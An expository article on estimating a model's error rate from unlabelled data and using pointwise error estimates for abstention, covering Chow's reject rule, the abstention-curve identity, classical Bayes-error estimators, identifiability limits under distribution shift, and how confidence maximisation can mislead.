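# Estimating a Model's Error Without Labels and Using the Estimate to Decide When It Should Abstain

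## Risk without labels and the option to abstain

Once a machine-learning model is in use, most of its inputs come without labels, which are recorded correct answers. A classifier reads scans before the biopsy results arrive, and a language model answers questions that nobody will mark. Unsupervised risk estimation tries to work out from unlabelled inputs how often a fixed model errs. Selective prediction lets the model abstain on some inputs so that it errs less often on the ones it answers. Both can use the probability that the model's answer to a given input is wrong. The average of this probability over all inputs is the error rate, and the model can abstain on any input where the probability exceeds a threshold.

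Selective prediction is much older than unsupervised risk estimation. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970, whose rejection rule assumes that all the relevant probabilities are known. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, named unsupervised risk estimation and listed circumstances that call for it. Hospitals may train diagnostic models on private records and release only the models, a company may sell a model as a black box and keep the training data, or the available labels may predate a change in the population. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses deployments in which labelled feedback is slow and expensive while unlabelled inputs keep arriving.

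Donmez and colleagues showed that in some cases an estimate from unlabelled data converges to the true risk, provided one already knows how often each label occurs in the population, as doctors often do for a disease. Every method in the field relies on some outside knowledge of this kind or another.

### Definitions and an example

The input is x, its label is y, and the model is f, so f(x) is the model's answer. The model stays fixed because the aim is to assess it rather than improve it. Source data are the labelled pairs (x, y) used to build or test the model. Target data are the unlabelled inputs the model now receives. A distribution shift is any difference between the source and target populations.

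The risk of a model is its expected loss on a population. Donmez and colleagues allow any loss, including squared error for models that predict a number. With right-or-wrong scoring the risk is simply the error rate:

R(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y).

The pointwise error is the same probability for one given input:

e(x) = P(Y ≠ f(x) | X = x).

The error e(x) is a probability because the input x does not always determine the label. Two patients can have indistinguishable scans when only one of them has the disease, so no single answer is right for both. Nobody observes e(x) directly, but a model usually gives each answer a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. For a classifier, this is often the largest of its output probabilities. A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time.

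Take 1,000 inputs that fall into four groups by confidence, and suppose the scores are calibrated.

| Confidence | Inputs | Pointwise error e(x) | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 0.10 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 0.30 | 45 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 0.45 | 22.5 |

Calibration guarantees only the average error within each group. The table is based on the stronger assumption that every input in a group has the same pointwise error.

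The expected number of wrong answers is 102.5, so the risk is 10.25%. No label went into that figure. It is the mean of the pointwise errors, and in general

R(f) = E[e(X)],

which holds for any model and any population, because averaging a conditional probability over the inputs gives back the overall probability. All the difficulty lies in obtaining e(x), or a usable stand-in for it, on the target data.

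Now let the model abstain. The rule is to answer if e(x) is at most t and to abstain otherwise, where t is the largest chance of error that the user will tolerate on a single answer. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, states the rule in these terms and adds what usually happens to the withheld inputs: they go to a human expert or a more powerful model, or wait until someone has collected more data. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, P(e(X) ≤ t). Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs only, and it too is an average of pointwise errors:

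selective risk = E[e(X) | e(X) ≤ t].

With t = 0.10, the model answers the groups at 0.99 and 0.90 and abstains on the rest, for a coverage of 80%. On average, 35 of the 800 answers are wrong, a selective risk of 4.375%. The 200 withheld inputs would have produced 67.5 errors, about two-thirds of the total if the model had answered everything. The selective risk is less than half the 10% threshold because the threshold caps the chance of error on each answer, and most answers have a much lower chance of error than 10%.

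A stricter threshold that accepts only the most confident group lowers the selective risk to 1% and the coverage to 50%. A looser threshold that rejects only the 50 least confident inputs gives a selective risk of about 8.4% and 95% coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this the risk-coverage trade-off, and they point out that a model can trivially avoid all errors by rejecting every input. A selective risk is therefore of little use without its coverage.

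Evaluations of language models have had this problem too. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) treats abstention by a language model as selective prediction and criticises the scores that earlier studies used. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus hallucination rate puts it halfway between. In the example, abstaining on the 200 doubtful inputs makes the model look worse by lowering overall accuracy from 89.75% to 76.5%, but also makes it look better by lowering the hallucination rate from 10.25% to 3.5%, even though its answers to the other 800 inputs are the same. To compare two methods, the paper adjusts the threshold of one until its coverage matches the other's, and then compares their risks.

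Using e(x) to withhold the least reliable fifth of the answers requires only that the confidence score rank the inputs correctly, but using it to estimate risk requires the values themselves to be right. If the four confidence values were changed to 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, the model would still answer the same 800 inputs, but averaging one minus the confidence would give an estimated risk of 22.5% instead of 10.25%. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) covers both uses. Its method fits a confidence estimator for reasoning models on unlabelled data, then ranks test questions by that confidence and withholds between 5% and 90% of them. Averaged over 360 trials, it had the best overall selective accuracy among the methods available in that setting.

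### Two worlds that look the same

The example simply assumed calibration. Somebody has to justify that assumption on the target data, and unlabelled inputs cannot do it by themselves.

Suppose the 1,000 inputs are yes-or-no questions, and compare the case in the table with one where the inputs are the same but every label is reversed. The same model gives the same answers and confidence scores in both cases, but reversing the labels changes each pointwise error from e(x) to 1 − e(x) and raises the risk from 10.25% to 89.75%. An abstention rule that relies on the confidence scores still answers the same 800 questions, but its selective risk is now 95.625%.

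An estimator that sees only the inputs and the model's outputs must return the same number in both worlds. The true risks differ by 79.5 percentage points, so the estimate must be off by at least 39.75 points in one of them. Randomizing the estimator does not help, because its output would have the same distribution in both worlds. A larger sample does not help either, because it only measures the mix of inputs more precisely, and that mix is the same in both worlds. Labelled source data also do not help, because nothing assumed so far requires the target labels to follow the same pattern as the source labels.

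Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, give a simple example. A model learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, and then the two definitions are swapped while the images stay the same. Images alone can't reveal the swap. Their estimator, which uses independent parts of the input, therefore has to assume that the model is at least roughly aligned with the true labels.

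The swapped digits are an extreme case, and knowing that a model beats guessing rules it out. Much milder ambiguities remain, and they can seriously distort an estimate. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source population and of the target inputs, one can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption about the shift fixes the target probabilities of each label given the input. If two different sets of label probabilities both fit the observations, then some classifier has a different accuracy under each, and we cannot tell from the observations which accuracy is the real one. So no single method can be right under every kind of shift.

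They illustrate the corollary with two overlapping bell curves, but a medical test shows the same thing with simpler arithmetic. In the source population, half the patients are ill. The test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, and the model answers "ill" whenever the test is positive, so it is wrong on 20% of patients. In the target population, only 42% of tests are positive, compared with 60% in the source. What is the model's error rate there?

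One possibility is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. Three in four patients with a positive result are then still ill, as are one in eight with a negative result, and the error rate has fallen to 17.75%. Another possibility is label shift, in which the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. Illness has then dropped to 20% of patients. The test still gives false positives to the same share of healthy patients, but there are now many more of them, and the error rate has risen to 26%. Both possibilities fit the observed data equally well, even though the model has improved under one and worsened under the other. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the disease and the test relate, which the unlabelled results do not contain.

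The same argument applies to rules for deciding what to output. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied prediction sets, where a model returns several plausible labels when a single one is too uncertain. They required the set to contain the true label often enough for each class separately. They constructed two target populations with identical source data and identical target inputs, but in one region of the inputs, a certain class occurs in only one of the populations. A rule that has to be reliable in both must list that class throughout the region, including in the population where the class is absent and listing it is unnecessary. More unlabelled inputs do not reduce the need for these extra listings.

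The same problem limits abstention even more severely. To keep every answer's chance of error at or below 10% in both of the yes-or-no worlds above, the model would have to refuse all 1,000 questions, because an answer with a 99% chance of being right in one world has a 99% chance of being wrong in the other. Han and colleagues note that theirs is a worst-case result for unrestricted shifts, and that assuming covariate shift, label shift or a bound on how far the two populations differ can restore a guarantee by ruling out some of the possible worlds. Without such an assumption, one needs labels from the target population, and in their setting halving the tolerated error in a threshold takes roughly four times as many labels.

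### The problem in AI safety

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included unsupervised risk estimation among practical research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody designed into a system. They discussed it under robustness to distribution shift, where they were less worried that performance drops than that the model gives no sign of it. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often reports high confidence in its wrong transcripts. A medical classifier that errs with high confidence never flags the case for a doctor. They therefore wanted a model that often performs well on new data and "knows when it is performing badly", ideally so that it can act conservatively or ask a person.

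Amodei and colleagues observed that even when the new data look nothing like the training data and a model cannot answer accurately, estimating its risk may still be possible, because the estimate then only has to show that the risk is large. Whether the error rate is 60% or 75% hardly matters when deciding to take a model out of service.

This is compatible with the result of Garg and colleagues that identifying a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best possible predictor. Their result covers arbitrary classifiers, and knowing the accuracy of every classifier would require the label probabilities for every input. The risk of one particular model is a single number, and many different assignments of labels to inputs produce the same number. An assumption about how the model's errors behave can therefore determine the risk without determining the individual labels.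 The risk can also be known when even the best predictor is poor. If the labels are fair coin tosses, for example, nobody can predict them, yet every model's risk is exactly 50%. Estimating risk without labels still requires assumptions, because in the yes-or-no example an alarm that stays quiet in the good world also stays quiet in the reversed one.

Amodei and colleagues were wary of the assumptions behind the available methods. Covariate shift allows an analyst to estimate target risk by reweighting labelled source examples, but they described it as a very strong assumption, and an untestable one because it concerns target labels that nobody has seen. Untestability is the more serious problem for safety, because if the assumption is false, a tool meant to detect silent failures will itself fail silently. They saw more promise in methods that model only the errors and leave the rest of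 the data unspecified, such as the estimator of Donmez and colleagues, though they doubted that these methods would scale beyond simple situations. Steinhardt, whose paper with Liang appeared the same year, was a co-author.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treats what a system should do after detecting that it is failing as a separate question. The natural response is to ask a person, but when the output is a long structured object, such as a full transcript, it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask anything. A system that can act could also gather information, for instance by moving closer to a speaker it cannot make out, or fall back on a cautious policy that someone has already checked. In 2016 the paper's authors knew of no work that combined such policies with detecting failures on unfamiliar data. Selective prediction, which withholds the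 output, suits a classifier whose doubtful cases can wait for a doctor, but it suits a robot less well. Elsewhere, the paper discusses the difficulty of defining a harmless default action and gives the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping may not be passive at all.

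## How the error rate follows from the abstention curve

The practice of rejecting every input whose chance of error exceeds a threshold began with reading machines. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered a machine that reads printed characters spoiled by worn type or by noise in its own circuits and may reject a character instead of reading it. He looked for both the rule with the lowest expected cost and the rule with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Highleyman (1962) points out that these rules are the same when every misreading has one fixed cost and every rejection has a smaller fixed cost.

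Thirteen years later, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed how to calculate such a machine's error rate from its rejection rates alone. The calculation uses the abstention curve A(t), the share of inputs whose pointwise error exceeds t, which Chow called the reject function.

### Chow's rule

Suppose we know the probability of each label for every input. The best single answer is then the most probable label, and its pointwise error is

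e(x) = 1 − max P(Y = y | X = x),

where the maximum runs over the labels y. Chow's rule is to abstain when the largest label probability is below 1 − t, which is the same as abstaining when e(x) exceeds t.

No other rule with the same coverage makes fewer errors on average. A different rule would have to answer some inputs with a pointwise error above t and abstain on equally many with a pointwise error of t or less. In the example of 1,000 inputs, with a threshold of 0.2, the model abstains on the 200 inputs where its confidence is 0.70 or 0.55. A rule that answers 50 of the inputs at 0.70 and abstains on 50 at 0.90 still covers 80% of the inputs, but it makes ten more errors on average.

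Ties in confidence slightly complicate the choice of threshold. If a hospital's doctors can review only 100 of the 1,000 cases, no threshold selects exactly 100, because the least confident group has 50 cases and the next has 150. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, note that Chow implicitly assumed there were no such jumps when he analysed a limited abstention rate in 1957. They proved that, in general, the best rule abstains at random within the tied group, which here means on a third of the 150 cases. Their method estimates the label probabilities from labelled data and then sets the threshold with unlabelled inputs, since the abstention rate depends only on which inputs arrive.

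The threshold can also be read as the loss assigned to an abstention. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) restates Chow's rule with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and λ for an abstention. The expected loss from answering is e(x), so abstaining has the lower expected loss exactly when e(x) is above λ.

### The area under the curve

Take a single input with a pointwise error of 0.3 and raise the threshold slowly from 0 to 1. The model abstains on this input until the threshold reaches 0.3 and answers it from then on. It therefore abstains over a range of thresholds whose length is 0.3, the pointwise error itself. The same holds for every input:

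e(x) = ∫₀¹ 1[e(x) > t] dt,

where the bracket equals 1 when the model abstains and 0 when it answers. Averaging both sides over the inputs turns the left side into the error rate and the bracket into the share of inputs on which the model abstains:

R(f) = ∫₀¹ A(t) dt.

The error rate of a model that answers everything is the area under its abstention curve.

To find the errors that remain after abstaining at a particular threshold t, stop the sweep at t. An input that the model answers at t has by then contributed its full pointwise error. A withheld input has contributed t, because the model abstained on it the whole way. The area up to t is therefore the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly plus t times the share it withholds. Subtracting the withheld part gives

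P(answered and wrong) = ∫₀ᵗ A(s) ds − t·A(t).

Dividing by the coverage, 1 − A(t), gives the selective risk. In the example, the curve is a step function, so its area is a sum of rectangles.

| Range of thresholds | Width | A(t) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0450 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
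| 0.45 to 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.1025, which matches the error rate of 10.25% found earlier by averaging. For t = 0.2, the area up to the threshold is 0.010 + 0.045 + 0.020 = 0.075, and t·A(t) is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The difference is 0.035, or 35 wrong answers per 1,000 inputs. Dividing 0.035 by the coverage of 0.8 gives the selective risk of 4.375%.

Neither calculation uses labels or the model's answers. If the model's thresholds are true error probabilities, someone who knows only how often it abstains at each threshold can calculate how often it is wrong.

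The curve also shows how many errors each further abstention removes. Slightly lowering the threshold t adds abstentions only on inputs whose pointwise error is close to t, so each one removes about t errors. Combes and Ferrie express this as the slope of the curve that plots errors against abstentions. In the example, abstaining on the 50 least confident inputs removes 0.45 errors per input. Abstaining on the next 150 removes 0.30 per input, and abstaining on the 300 after that removes 0.10.

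Chow derived the relation for a classifier that always picks the most probable label, but the argument above did not use that assumption. The relation holds for any fixed model, provided that A(t) comes from the pointwise errors of the model's own answers. If a model picks a label whose true probability is 0.4 when the other label has 0.6, its pointwise error is 0.6, whereas one minus the largest label probability is 0.4. Averaging that second quantity over all inputs gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on the population.

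Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the relation using the distribution of the largest label probability, w. Their threshold is a minimum confidence, so it corresponds to 1 − t here. The error left after abstaining is the integral of 1 − w over the answered inputs, again as a share of all inputs, not just the answered ones. They also derive a lower bound. Every withheld input has a chance of error above t, so the full error rate is at least t·A(t). If the model abstains on 20% of inputs at t = 0.2, for example, its error rate is at least 4%. For yes-or-no questions answered with the more probable label, there is also an upper bound, because the chance of error on any input is at most 0.5. In the same example, the answered 80% of inputs contribute at most 16 percentage points and the withheld 20% at most 10, so the error rate is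 at most 26%. This one point on the curve gives only a range, and the rest of the curve is needed to narrow it to 10.25%.

Combes and Ferrie apply the relation to a case where the probabilities are known from quantum mechanics. A device emits one of two known quantum states with equal probability, and no measurement can always tell them apart because they are so similar. The experimenter may report "don't know" for a penalty of 0.3. With the best measurement for that penalty, the abstention rate for one such pair of states is 72.4%, and the area under the abstention curve up to the threshold of 0.3 is about 0.26. Subtracting 0.3 × 0.724 leaves about 0.043, so about 4.3% of all trials end in a wrong report, or between 15% and 16% of the trials that get an answer.

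### Fukunaga and Kessell's test and estimate

Outside physics, the probabilities usually come from a model fitted to labelled cases. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of optimum error-reject functions*, used Chow's relation to test such a model on unlabelled samples. If the model describes how the inputs in each class are distributed, it also predicts how often it should abstain at each threshold. One can then count how often it abstains on new inputs. If the observed and predicted rates differ by more than chance would explain, the model does not describe the inputs accurately.

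For instance, suppose a blood measurement follows one bell curve in healthy patients and another in ill patients, each with a standard deviation of one unit, and the two groups are equally common. The true averages are 1.2 units apart, but a small labelled sample has put them 2 units apart around the same midpoint. The fitted model predicts an error rate of 15.9% and, at t = 0.2, an abstention rate of 33%. On real patients it abstains 44% of the time. Chance typically moves the abstention rate by about 1.5 percentage points in a sample of 1,000 patients, so the 11-point gap is easily large enough for the test to reject the model.

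In this example, computing the error rate from the observed abstention rates gives too low a figure. The area under the observed curve is about 19.7%, while the true error rate is 27.4%. The figure is closer to the truth than the model's own prediction because data from the new patients correct the model's estimate of how often doubtful measurements occur. However, the pointwise error the model assigns to each measurement is still too low. Fukunaga and Kessell found that the estimate from the observed abstention rate also understates the actual error for normal distributions with estimated parameters. Its performance depends on the ratio of labelled design samples to the number of measurements per case. With few cases and many measurements, chance differences between the groups look like real ones, and the fitted groups end up too far apart.

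A year later, Fukunaga and Kessell (1973) stopped assuming bell curves. In *Nonparametric Bayes error estimation using unclassified samples*, they estimated the pointwise error at each unlabelled input from the labelled cases around it and then averaged the estimates. In the nearest-neighbour version, if four of the five most similar labelled cases are ill and one is healthy, the estimated pointwise error is 0.2. They also tried the Parzen method, which weights nearby cases by distance.

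Averaging known pointwise errors gives a more precise estimate of the error rate than counting mistakes on the same number of labelled inputs. The count depends on which inputs are drawn and which answers happen to be wrong, while the average depends only on which inputs are drawn. For 1,000 inputs drawn from the population in the example, the standard deviation of the estimated error rate is 0.96 percentage points with counting and 0.40 with averaging. Counting would need about 5,700 labelled inputs to match this. Fukunaga and Kessell also report that averaging has lower variance than counting when the labelled design set is large.

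The nearest-neighbour average still tends to be too low, because its expected value is a lower bound on the Bayes error. A modified version, used alongside it, estimates the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier itself and therefore gives an upper bound.

The estimate is biased downward because the formula always takes the smaller of the two estimated label probabilities as the error, so overestimating a label's probability in one sample and underestimating it in another do not cancel. For example, if both labels are equally likely for an input, the pointwise error is 0.5. If we estimate that error from two observed labels, half the time the labels agree and the estimate is 0, and half the time they differ and the estimate is 0.5. The average estimate is 0.25, half the true value.

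*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that with two classes, and probabilities estimated from several independent labels per input, the average never overstates the Bayes error in expectation. It also shows that the bias shrinks quickly when few inputs have class probabilities near 50%. For a set of 10,000 images with about 50 human labels each, the paper bounds the bias at 0.276 percentage points, compared with 55.7 under the previous bound. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) extends the averaging formula to errors with unequal weights and uses it to estimate how much accuracy must be lost to meet a fairness requirement.

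### Heikkila's simulations

*Estimation of Classifier's Performance with Error Counting* (Heikkila, 1992) compares these estimators in more than 80,000 simulated two-class cases. Heikkila was interested in satellite imaging, where labelled pixels are scarce but a whole scene can serve as unlabelled test data. The table gives his results for eight measurements per input and 40 labelled design cases. Each entry is the average estimate in percent, with its standard deviation in brackets. This version of the abstention method uses the votes of nearest neighbours.

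| True Bayes error | Counting errors | Averaging pointwise errors | Abstention rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1 | 25.6 (10.6) | 23.8 (6.0) | 26.1 (7.8) |
| 10.0 | 9.7 (6.3) | 9.9 (3.0) | 14.5 (5.9) |
| 5.0 | 4.9 (5.0) | 5.5 (2.2) | 7.5 (3.3) |
| 1.0 | 0.9 (2.3) | 1.5 (1.1) | 1.7 (1.2) |

Averaging pointwise errors gave an estimate with roughly half the standard deviation of the one from counting. The averaged estimate was too high at low error rates, reaching 1.5% when the true error was 1%. Each figure in the table is the midpoint of a lower and an upper estimate, so this doesn't contradict Fukunaga and Kessell. At a true error of 1%, the lower estimate was correct and the upper one was 2%. Heikkila suggested using the lower estimate alone when errors are rare. That is reasonable for his simulations, but someone who doesn't know the error rate has to guess whether errors are rare, and at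 a true error of 25.1% even the midpoint was too low.

In simulations where 5% of the training cases were extreme outliers and the classifier assumed normal distributions, averaging pointwise errors understated a true Bayes error of 25% by 11 percentage points. With 50% outliers, the estimate was 18 points too low. The outliers had widened the fitted distributions, but the unlabelled test cases were not as spread out. Nearest-neighbour and Parzen methods were much less sensitive, because distant outliers are rarely among the cases near an input. Heikkila therefore recommended averaging pointwise errors with a nonparametric classifier.

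### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's relation is exact when the estimated pointwise errors are exact, and most problems in practice come from inaccuracies in those estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones, and that they proposed a separate threshold for each class instead.

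If a model's confidence is calibrated on the target data, the area under the curve built from that confidence is the true error rate of the model's own answers. This holds even if easy and hard inputs share the same confidence value, so the confidence need not be the true probability for each input. The formula for the errors left after abstaining also holds, as long as the model abstains based on that confidence. Calibration is not enough to estimate the Bayes error, however. Ushio and colleagues describe two classes that do not overlap, so a perfect classifier exists and the Bayes error is zero. If the classes are equally common, a score that assigns probability 0.5 to every input is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50%. They prove that ranking the inputs correctly is enough to repair the estimate, but only if each input also has one genuine label.

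Fukunaga and Kessell's 1972 test checks the probabilities only indirectly, through the mix of inputs. It can detect classes that the model has placed too far apart, as in the blood-measurement example, and it has a good chance of detecting distributions stretched by outliers. It can also detect an increase in doubtful inputs, so it may raise an alarm even when the error estimate is correct. Suppose the four groups in the example change from 500, 300, 150 and 50 inputs to 400, 300, 225 and 75, while the pointwise error in each group stays the same. The abstention rate at t = 0.2 rises from the predicted 20% to 30%, and the test rejects the old model of the inputs. The area under the new curve still gives the correct error rate, about 13.5%.

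A statistical package has offered a cruder warning of this kind. SAS Institute's *Posterior Probability Error-Rate Estimates* (1999) describes how its software implements the Fukunaga–Kessell average and notes that the estimate does not require the true group of each observation. The software also estimates an error rate for each group, and these rates can be negative. If an analyst specifies that half of 100 cases belong to group A, and the program assigns 80 cases to A with an average probability of 0.9, the estimated error rate for A is 1 − (80 × 0.9)/50, or minus 44%. The negative rate reveals a mismatch between the assumed and actual group sizes, but the overall estimate, which is one minus the average of the largest probabilities, would look normal.

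None of these checks can detect a change in the labels that leaves the inputs unchanged. The two-worlds argument applies to them too, even when the change is much milder than reversing every label. Heikkila's simulations suggest how weakly the average can respond to labels. When 29% of the design labels were wrong and the classifier assumed normal distributions, the counted error rate rose by 15 percentage points and the averaged error rate by only 2. He valued this robustness, which is useful if the aim is to estimate the Bayes error under correct labels.

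Ushio and colleagues found a mismatch between annotators' uncertainty and the original labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The original labels came from web searches for each category, done before the images were shrunk, and people then filtered out the mistakes. For CIFAR-10H, a later version, about 50 people labelled each shrunken image, and they often disagreed. When the task is to separate animals from everything else, averaging their uncertainty gives an estimated Bayes error above the 0.05% error rate that an existing classifier achieves on the original labels. No classifier can beat the true Bayes error, so this comparison, which required the original labels, showed that the probabilities came from a different labelling process.

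The same thing can happen in a deployed system when, for example, doctors adopt a broader definition of a disease and the scans stay the same. Suppose the pointwise errors in the four groups rise from 0.01, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45 to 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50, while the inputs and the model's confidence scores do not change. The model still abstains on 20% of inputs at t = 0.2, as predicted, and the area under the curve built from its confidence is still 10.25%. But its true error rate is now 19.5%, and the error rate among the 800 inputs it answers has risen from 4.375% to 13.75%.

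## What maximising expected accuracy implies for abstaining

A model's expected accuracy is the mean of 1 − e(x) over its inputs, which is one minus its error rate. Maximising it has different implications for abstaining depending on whether one chooses the answer to a single input, the set of inputs to answer, or the model itself. The first two choices leave the probabilities fixed, but choosing a model also changes the confidence scores, so mean confidence can rise while accuracy falls.

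### Choosing an answer

The best answer to a single input is the most probable label, which is right with probability q = 1 − e(x). If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining never raises the expected score. Even guessing a stranger's birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Abstaining on the 200 doubtful inputs in the example of 1,000 therefore lowers the score, even though most of the errors are among them.

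*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) studies systems that check scientific claims against published evidence, and its assumptions are at the opposite extreme. Wrongly supporting a claim incurs the largest loss, wrongly refuting one incurs a smaller loss, and abstaining incurs none. Since no loss is negative, a system that abstains on every claim achieves the lowest possible loss. The paper's stated objective avoids this by minimising the error rate among answered claims while requiring a certain coverage.

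A penalty for wrong answers lies between these extremes. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score from answering is

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L,

which is positive only when q is above L/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule with an error threshold of t = 1/(1 + L). The table gives the average score per input in the example, starting with the 500 most confident inputs and adding one group at a time.

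| Penalty L | Answer if confidence exceeds | 500 answered | 800 answered | 950 answered | All answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.765 | 0.870 | 0.8975 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.485 | 0.695 | 0.710 | 0.6925 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.480 | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.590 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.150 | −0.025 |

With a penalty of 3, answering only the two most confident groups scores 0.66, compared with 0.59 for answering everything. With a penalty of 9, the inputs at 0.90 are exactly on the threshold, so answering them doesn't change the expected score.

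The rule works only if q is the true chance of being right. If answers given with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, each one loses 0.6 points on average at L = 3, and the model should have abstained.

### Choosing which inputs to answer

When the coverage is fixed in advance, the size of the penalty L no longer affects which inputs the model should answer. With n answers, the expected score is (1 + L) times the sum of their chances of being right, minus Ln. Since n is fixed, the best choice for any L is to keep the inputs with the highest q, as under Chow's rule.

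Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models on two collections of scientific claims and biomedical questions. The models differed only modestly in raw accuracy, but withholding low-confidence conclusions substantially reduced the error rate at moderate coverage.

Answering only the inputs with low estimated error can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the estimate is 5% for a random half of the inputs and 15% for the rest. The estimates average 10% over all inputs, which is correct. If the model answers only the half with low estimates, its coverage halves and its estimated error rate falls to 5%, but its actual error rate is still 10%.

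This happens even though the noise is unbiased, meaning that the estimate for any given input is right on average. Abstention needs calibrated estimates, and these are not calibrated, because the model is wrong on 10% of the inputs marked 5%. A calibrated estimate would be 10% for every input and would give no reason to prefer one input over another.

Stricter selection widens the gap between estimated and actual error. Suppose the estimates are normally distributed around the true 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The half of the inputs with the lowest estimates then has an average estimate of 7.6%, and the lowest tenth averages 4.7%, but both sets have an actual error rate of 10%.

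When inputs differ in difficulty, answering only those with the lowest estimated error reduces the error rate, but by less than the estimates indicate. Suppose half the inputs have a true error of 5% and half 15%, and each estimate is 5 percentage points too high or too low with equal probability. A quarter of the inputs then have an estimate of zero. Answering only these lowers the true error rate from 10% to 5%, while the estimated error rate falls to zero.

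A second estimate with independent noise can remove this optimism. In the first example, the second estimate would be 5% or 15% equally often on the selected inputs, which averages to the correct 10%. But it must be unbiased, which is another assumption to justify. Checking some of the selected answers against labels also works, and some statistical bounds correct for the selection in advance.

The confidence score of Abdaljalil and colleagues has a related weakness. Their method splits a claim into conditions and measures the gap between the evidence for and against each one. Its confidence in the conclusion is the largest gap among the essential conditions, so a claim with more conditions is more likely to get a high score by luck. But the method accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every essential condition, so each extra condition is another way for accepting the claim to be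 a mistake.

El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, when the aim is to make no errors, the best selection rule is to answer only where all the candidate rules that fit the labelled sample agree, rather than to rank inputs by a confidence score. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood measurement exceeds some unknown cutoff. In a labelled sample, the highest healthy reading is 4.1 and the lowest ill reading is 4.6. Every cutoff between the two fits the sample, so the model answers below 4.1 and above 4.6 and abstains in between. It makes no errors if such a cutoff exists and the labels contain no noise. For a finite set of candidate rules, the upper bound on the share of inputs rejected is inversely proportional to the number of labelled cases. With linear classifiers, which separate the classes by a straight boundary, the model must reject every input in some populations.

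### Choosing the model

Suppose a hospital has two diagnostic models and only unlabelled scans to compare them on. If both models are calibrated on those scans, their mean confidence equals their accuracy, so the hospital can correctly choose the one with the higher mean confidence. But suppose one is the model from the example, with a mean confidence of 0.8975, and the other gives the same answers but always with 0.99 confidence. The hospital would choose the second model, although the two are equally accurate. It would choose a third model over both if that model called every patient healthy with complete certainty, even if half the patients were ill.

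A developer who trains a model to maximise its own confidence runs into the same problem. Multiplying a classifier's raw scores by a large number before converting them to probabilities pushes its confidence towards 1 without changing any of its answers. Developers often maximise confidence by minimising entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely and zero when the model is certain.

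*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) uses entropy minimisation to adapt image classifiers to new conditions such as blur or noise. It adjusts scale and shift settings inside the network to make the model's predictions on incoming unlabelled images more certain. This reduced errors on corrupted images in the paper's tests. It can work when most of the initial predictions are right, because the adjustments that make those predictions more certain may also correct some of the others.

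The same process can also spread errors. Suppose the model classifies ten scans correctly, giving "ill" a probability of 73% on eight of them and 27% on the other two, and the adaptation can only raise or lower the score for "ill" by the same amount on every scan. Raising the score reduces the average entropy, because the model becomes more certain about eight scans and less certain about only two. Raising it further pushes the probability of "ill" above 50% for the two healthy patients as well. When the probability reaches 98% for the eight, it is 88% for the other two, so the model now calls everyone ill. Its mean confidence has risen from 73% to 96%, while its accuracy has fallen from 100% to 80%.

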